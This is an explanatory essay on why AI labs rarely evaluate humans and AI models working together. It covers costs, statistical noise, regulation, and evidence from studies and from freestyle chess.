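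Each of these trials compares people with and without AI, unlike the tests in the system cards above. But their results don't apply to later models. OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks after the Penda results, and readers can't tell from the 16% reduction whether GPT-5 would have prevented more errors. The studies also measured different things, so readers can't use them to compare OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models. By contrast, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 both include HealthBench.

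### What the Economic Index counts as augmentation

The Anthropic Economic Index is a recurring study of how people use Claude. Anthropic uses a model to sort conversations by how the user and Claude divide the work. In "automation", the user hands Claude a task and has little further involvement, or only passes back the results of each attempt. In "augmentation", the user refines the work with Claude, learns from Claude or asks it to check something.

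| Report | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 57% | 43% |
| September 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| January 2026 | 52% | 45% |

These figures cover Claude's consumer app. Businesses that build Claude into their own software automate much more. In the September report, 77% of their use counted as automation.

Vaccaro and colleagues use "human augmentation" to mean a gain over people working alone. The index uses "augmentation" differently, and a conversation can count as augmentation even if the person ends up with a worse result than they would have without Claude. If a model wrote poor first drafts, users might spend more time revising them with it, which could raise the augmentation share.

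Unlike the trials, the index repeats its measurements, but each report reflects the habits of whoever is using Claude at the time, so a change between reports could come from a new model, a new feature or a different mix of customers. Anthropic's AI Fluency Index, which tracks habits such as checking facts, has the same limitation.

### What the law asks for

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to evaluate their most powerful models with methods at least as good as the state of the art. The code lists studies with human participants, which it calls "human uplift studies", as one example, along with question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming and simulations, but it doesn't require uplift studies. These evaluations are for what the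 code calls systemic risks, such as help with weapons or harmful manipulation, so even a lab that chose an uplift study wouldn't have to test whether its model helps people with useful work.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of those risks and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. One of these risks is that a model gives expert-level help with making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. That harm depends on what a person can do with the model, but the law lets developers choose how to test for it.

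New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and it gives them 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. Neither the RAISE Act nor California's SB 53 requires a study with human participants. SB 53 does require a new report with each frontier model, but the assessments in it cover only catastrophic risk. The labs' trials of useful work have no comparable regular schedule.

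## Why evaluation of the pair has rarely become standard

Labs have tested people and models together in separate studies, so they know how to do it. No frontier lab seems to have explained why it doesn't do this for every release, so the usual explanations are inferences about what labs want or can manage. One way to test these explanations is to check whether they fit both the methods that labs adopted and the ones they ignored.

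| Evaluation | Who takes part each time | How a new model gets a score | Regular use by labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static benchmarks | Nobody | Run the same script | Yes |
| Tau-bench | A simulated user | Run the same script | Yes |
| Chatbot Arena | Unpaid visitors | Collect votes against models already listed | Yes |
| Uplift trials | Experts or novices | Recruit again, often for a changed task | Yes, for dangerous uses |
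| Dynabench | Mostly paid writers | Pay people to attack the new model | Only the saved questions |
| HALIE, ChatBench, RealHumanEval | Paid crowd workers or programmers | Recruit again | No |
| CheckMate | Volunteer mathematicians | Recruit again | No |
| METR's developer trial | Paid professionals | Recruit again, if developers will work without AI | No |

Arena and uplift trials both depend on people, and labs adopted both. The need for people can't be the whole explanation.

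### Cost

ChatBench shows how cheap a pair evaluation can be. Chang and colleagues paid 650 workers $5.00 each, plus $0.10 per correct answer on about 12 questions. If everyone had answered every question correctly, the bill before the recruitment website's fees would have been:

650 × ($5.00 + 12 × $0.10) = $4,030

The study covered two models, so the pay came to about $2,000 per model. Trials with experts or long tasks cost much more. Few have a published cost, so the last two rows of this table are estimates based on METR's hourly rate of $150 for the biologists and HALIE's $18 for the novices.

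| Study | Working time | Estimated pay |
|---|---|---|
| ChatBench, 650 crowd workers | One short session each | Up to $4,030 |
| METR's first trial, 16 developers | About 490 hours | $74,000 |
| Anthropic's virology protocol trial for Claude Mythos Preview, 28 biologists | Up to 448 hours | $67,000 |
| The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 153 novices | Up to 23,868 hours | $430,000 |

These figures leave out graders, laboratory space and researchers' time. Even so, they are evidence against cost as the main reason frontier labs rarely evaluate people and models together. Anthropic has run several of the expensive trials, but no frontier lab appears to have repeated the cheaper ChatBench for a new model.

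Cost better explains why universities and non-profits rarely evaluate the pair. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had used law students to study AI in legal work because practising lawyers were too expensive. If such studies cost less, outside researchers might have kept a pair benchmark up to date themselves, as METR did with its time horizon.

### Delay

A lab that wants a result in its system card has to get it before release. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial lasted eight weeks, which is hard to fit in when labs release several models a year. But some pair evaluations are much faster. CheckMate collected its data in two and a half weeks, and the participants in Anthropic's virology trial worked for three days. METR's time-horizon evaluation, which needs no new participants, takes one to two weeks in practice.

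Delay also can't explain why labs don't publish pair results after a release. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested a cheap way to get them. Companies often give a new product to some customers before others, and if the order is unrelated to the customers' abilities, researchers can compare those who have it with those still waiting. The company would still need to measure how well each group did its work, and usage logs may not contain that information.

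### Noise and comparisons between models

Each new study of people working with a model needs new participants, so it is harder to repeat for another model than a benchmark, where a script gives every model the same questions. Another person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described reviewers asking for results on other models, saying "It's not a static benchmark that you can just rerun."

A larger sample can reduce the noise. Suppose a lab wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two models, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of answers it needs for each model is roughly:

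n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the typical accuracy of people using the models, and d is the difference to detect. If people are right about 75% of the time and the models differ by 3 points, n is about 3,270. At nine answers per person, as in ChatBench, that takes about 360 people per model. Answers from the same person tend to be alike, so the number of people needed might be nearer 650 per model. At ChatBench's rates, 650 people would cost about $4,000.

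A lab can afford a precise comparison on quiz questions, but it couldn't easily find 650 virologists, so noise is a serious obstacle in studies that need such experts. Detecting a 1-point gap between models also takes nine times as many people as detecting a 3-point gap, and involving people can narrow the gap, as it did in ChatBench.

People also change over time. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that the same group would perform differently six months later because they would have more practice with language models. A lab can deal with this by retesting the old model alongside the new one, as METR did in its fixed-task pilot, but that roughly doubles the number of people needed.

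Labs have accepted a lot of noise in other evaluations. They reported tau-bench scores even though the choice of simulated customer changed one agent's success rate on its tasks by 15 points. They may not have known how large the effect was, since Jain and Sandhu measured it only in 2026.

### Results that depend on the interface and the user

When people do badly with a model, the cause may be the model, the chat window or the people. A system card describes a model, but many customers use that model through other companies' software, so a score from the lab's own app might not apply to them.

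Tests of the model alone have a version of this limitation too. In ChatBench, GPT-4o's scores when tested alone depended heavily on whether it had to reply with one letter. Evaluators deal with this by choosing a set-up and describing it, and they can do the same when they test people with a model. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a coding benchmark, gave every participant the same online version of a widely used code editor with the same kind of AI assistance. The result still applies only to that editor, but anyone can reuse the set-up with another model.

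### No automatic score to train against

Developers use many tests to improve a model as well as to measure it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, software scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sierra's tau²-bench suits this kind of training well because software can check every finished task.

Software can often score a pair too. It can mark a ChatBench answer or a HALIE crossword, and CentaurEval runs hidden tests on the finished code. The person is harder to automate than the scoring. ChatBench's workers each held nine conversations for at most $6.20, or about 69 cents per conversation. At that rate, a million practice conversations would cost about $690,000. Simulating the user's side, at Jain and Sandhu's prices for simulated customers, would cost between $6,000 and $180,000 and avoid the wait for a person to type.

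This explains why labs prefer simulated users during development, but not why system cards leave out pair scores, since labs can report results they don't train on. Uplift trials, for example, have no automatic score and take experts days to complete, and labs still report them.

### Interest in autonomous agents

Labs may care less about evaluating the pair because they expect models to do more and more work alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that engineers working with AI currently do better than either alone, but that this period may be "very brief" (Slashdot, *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*). A lab that believes this has little reason to build a lasting measure of the pair. But Amodei was talking about jobs, and the link to Anthropic's choice of evaluations is an inference.

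Research habits also favor testing AI systems alone. Kulveit and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers usually call a problem solved when a system working alone beats people. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* traces this to the Turing Test, in which a machine succeeds by passing for a human. It adds that many machine-learning teams have little experience of designing experiments with human participants.

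However, labs also have some commercial interest in people working with their models. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) classed more than half of its Claude conversations as augmentation, so many of Anthropic's users worked with the model, although business customers automate much more. A lab could also advertise that people do better work with its model, and OpenAI did publish the error reductions from its trial in Nairobi's clinics.

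*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the online freelance marketplace Upwork, accepts work from an AI agent alone or from an agent with human help. It uses 322 real jobs from the site. Expert freelancers wrote between 5 and 20 criteria for each job, and other freelancers mark the submitted work. Upwork depends on people continuing to do such jobs, which may be why its researchers included the pair, but one company is too little evidence to show that commercial interest determines what gets measured.

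### Results that might embarrass a lab

Pair results can be unflattering to the model. In METR's study, developers were slower with AI. In ChatBench, people using GPT-4o did worse at maths than GPT-4o did alone, and people did nearly as well with a smaller model, even though it trailed GPT-4o on its own. A lab that charges more for its larger model has a reason not to publish a result showing that people do almost as well with the smaller one.

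There is no evidence that a lab has hidden a pair result for this reason, and labs do publish some results that make AI look bad. Anthropic published its trial in which developers who had used AI did worse on a later quiz. Three of the uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed will probably remain unpublished because of security or commercial concerns. The commercial concerns could include embarrassment, but they could equally be about trade secrets. A public register of planned studies would help settle this, because outsiders could see which results never appeared.

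### Free to repeat, or needed for a decision

Once Arena, tau-bench or a static benchmark has been built, a lab can add a model with little effort, and the result appears beside those of competitors' models. HALIE, ChatBench and METR's developer trial lack this combination. Uplift trials lack it too, but they help labs decide whether a model needs extra protection before release.

A test of how well people do ordinary work with a model has neither advantage, because the lab would have to recruit people every time and could release the model whatever the result. This explanation is an inference from a few cases, but it fits all of them better than cost or delay does. It implies that if an outside body paid for a ChatBench-style study of each new model and published the results in one table, labs would start to quote them. If they ignored the table even though it was free and well known, embarrassment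 or lack of interest would become more likely explanations.

### Centaur evaluations

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* that researchers improve what they measure, so testing models alone pushes development towards replacing people. They use the term "centaur evaluations" for tests in which a person and an AI system solve a task together, after the freestyle chess term for a person who plays with a computer's help. In their view, these evaluations would push development towards helping people, and could measure qualities such as helpfulness directly.

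The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page sets out what such an evaluation must specify: who the person is and what training they may have, what the person and the model can see and do, and how to score the result. It then treats the pair like a firm that uses capital and labour:

Y = fᵢ(K, L)

Y is the pair's performance with model i, K is the computing budget in tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), and L is the number of minutes of human time. With K at zero, the formula gives the human-alone score, and with L at zero it gives the AI-alone score. In this invented example, K is the same throughout:

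| Minutes of human time | Score with model A | Score with model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 70 |
| 10 | 70 | 76 |
| 20 | 78 | 78 |

Model B is clearly better for a company that wants the model to work without human help. For a company whose staff will spend 20 minutes on each case anyway, the models are equally good, so the cheaper one is the better buy. The table also shows that the first ten minutes of human time add 2 points per minute with model A, but only 0.6 with model B.

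Measuring the pair at several time limits is more informative than a single pair score, and the AI-alone score becomes one point on the curve instead of a rival measure. It also costs more, because each extra time limit requires more participants. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab suggests recruiting crowd workers, comparing groups of a product's real users, and holding competitions in which teams share transcripts of how they worked. Haupt and Brynjolfsson have not yet shown how well this works in practice. According to the project page, their own evaluations were still in preparation.

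CentaurEval gave 45 experienced programmers coding tasks with and without AI. People alone passed 18.89% of the time, the models alone 0.67%, and people with AI 31.11%, so uplift and synergy were both about 12 points.

Luo and colleagues' choice of tasks makes the synergy hard to interpret. They wanted tasks that need both partners, so they added vague requirements, diagrams and poorly documented old code to simple programming problems. They kept a type of task only if a standard model solved at most 5% of its examples and several leading models each solved at most 10%. The AI-alone score was therefore bound to be close to zero. The results show that people can make AI useful on tasks it fails alone, but not how common such tasks are in real work. Newer models may also solve some of these tasks alone, and the benchmark will then need new ones.

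### Kulveit and colleagues' proposal

Kulveit and colleagues want labs to report how well people work with each new model alongside the model's standalone scores. They would keep standalone tests, and they accept that a self-driving car, for instance, must pass one. They propose three tiers of evaluation, starting with standalone benchmarks, then simulated users, and then real participants. The third tier would be for testing systems close to release or establishing how well people and AI do together in a new field.

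They also answer the objections they expect:

| Objection | Their reply | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Involving people is slow and expensive. | Researchers can share platforms, hire recruitment firms as drug trials do, and save real participants for the last tier. | Arena shows that a shared platform can work, but its visitors come for free chatbots. Few people would do a set task without pay. |
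| This isn't core AI research. | Teaching a model to ask good questions or express uncertainty is a technical problem. | The Oxford medical trial supports this, since users left out symptoms that a good question might have brought out. |
| Researchers in human-computer interaction already have methods for this. | Those methods rely on surveys and trained observers, which don't scale to hundreds of remote and often anonymous submissions. | The reply identifies a problem without solving it. Nobody has yet shown which signals in a log can replace an observer. |
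| People vary, so results are hard to reproduce. | Researchers can test the same people in several conditions, use larger samples and measure each person's skill with AI. | This works for crowd workers. It is much harder with scarce experts. |
| Good collaboration is subjective. | Researchers can combine task results with observed behaviour and tested questionnaires. | The task results are essential, because METR's developers were confidently wrong about their own speed. |
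| Collaboration takes too many forms for one test. | Each form can have its own measures, such as errors caught when a person supervises an AI. | This is sensible, but more measures make models harder to compare. |

They suggest starting with a study of real issues from open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Participants would work in one of four conditions: a person alone, AI alone, a person and AI working at the same time, or a person and AI taking turns (for example, the AI writes a draft and the person edits it). The researchers would count resolved issues, measure the time taken, check whether reviewers accepted the code, and record whether people were right to accept or overrule the AI. They would also test people without AI before and after the study, to see whether working with it had improved their skills.

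METR's first trial had about 123 issues in each of two conditions, at two hours per issue. Testing that many issues in each of the three conditions that involve people would take about 740 hours and cost about $111,000 at $150 an hour. METR's estimate had a wide margin of error, so a study of this size might still miss moderate differences.

The person-alone condition could also run into METR's later problem, that developers no longer want to work without AI. Researchers can partly avoid this if the AI alone clearly beats people alone, because they can then calculate synergy from just the AI-alone and pair scores. They would lose the uplift figure, but nobody would have to give up AI except in a small check to confirm that people alone do worse.

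### The case for testing the model alone

Testing a model alone has advantages that no reform would remove. A researcher can repeat the test on another model, change one setting and run it again, or go back to an old model years later. Some agents also work for hours with nobody watching, so a standalone test matches how they are used. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because of what it could do by itself.

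Another argument, which researchers who study collaboration often hear, is that people may soon have little to add. A speaker in Snorkel AI's *Collaborative Gym* recalls people asking whether a larger model would make the work pointless, and replies that many of the problems remained with GPT-5.5. But the speaker builds tests of collaboration, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

Chess has a longer record, and even in the best years for human-computer teams, their advantage over computers alone depended on the measure. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a year later Kasparov played the first match in which both players could consult a computer. From 2005 to 2008, a series of "freestyle" tournaments allowed any mixture of people and machines. The University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compared 850 performances from those tournaments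 with a similar number by computers alone, using a later chess program to rate the moves. Of the 100 performances that most often matched the moves the program rated best, 85 came from the freestyle tournaments. When the study ranked performances by average error size instead, the freestyle ones did slightly worse than those by computers alone.

By 2014, the advantage of centaurs (humans playing with the help of chess engines) over engines alone was small. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports 96 games between the two. The centaurs won 24, drew 59 and lost 13, for a score of 53.5 to 42.5. They played White, which gives a slight advantage, in 54 of the games. Weighting the two colours equally reduces their share of the points from about 55.7% to 54.4%. If the two sides were equally strong, a split of wins at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten.

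According to Nickel, who directed the tournament, people contributed by comparing several engines, deciding which positions deserved more analysis, and choosing between moves that the engines rated equally. But they also made operating mistakes and used time that an engine would have spent calculating. In 2017, an engine playing alone won a freestyle tournament in which the best centaur came third.

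In correspondence chess, players have days to think and may use engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes winning games by preparing moves whose strength the engines of the time had missed. Engines based on neural networks then removed most of these chances. Edwards won the 32nd world championship with just two wins, one of them due to an opponent's clerical error. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records that 126 of the 136 games in the next final were draws and that the other ten were wins only because a player had died.

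These draws are weaker evidence against centaurs than they look. Everyone in the final could use an engine, so the results don't compare a centaur with an engine alone. No player contributed enough to beat another, but this could also happen if good play by both sides nearly always leads to a draw.

Software now does even the job of choosing between chess engines. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) describes a system that combines up to ten versions of a chess program and switches to another when one gets stuck. The system played better than the original program alone.

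Chess therefore supports the view that a person's contribution can shrink to almost nothing, but it also shows that this can take a long time. Centaurs still had a narrow lead 17 years after a computer beat the world champion. Chess is also unusually favourable to machines, because an engine has complete information about the board and the rules define what counts as winning. A chatbot has no information about a patient's stiff neck until the patient mentions it, and an agent can't look up which of two acceptable designs a customer would prefer. A stronger model may get better at asking for such information, but a person still has to provide it.

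### What evidence would favour each side

The four-condition study would be most useful if researchers ran it on several successive models, using issues they had not selected for being hard for AI. If pairs kept resolving more issues than the AI alone, or if the model that scored best alone was often not the best one to work with, labs would have a strong reason to report pair scores. HALIE's reversals and ChatBench's shrinking gap give some support for reporting them, but both results come from old models.

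The result would be the opposite if pairs resolved no more issues than the AI alone and reviewers liked their code no better, even though a person had spent hours on the work. Anthropic's virology trial had a similar result, since Mythos Preview alone did about as well as the biologists who used it. But that trial was small and gave the model a fully specified task.

The need for trials with people depends as much on prediction as on synergy. Labs could skip most of these trials if scores for the model alone, or tests with simulated users, accurately predicted how people would do with models the researchers had not yet studied. In ChatBench, the model's own accuracy only weakly predicted its users' accuracy. The trained simulator predicted it better, but Chang and colleagues didn't test the simulator on a new model.

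Neither result would remove the need to evaluate the pair when a person has to stay involved in the work. A hospital whose doctors must sign every diagnosis would still need to know how well they diagnose with each model.
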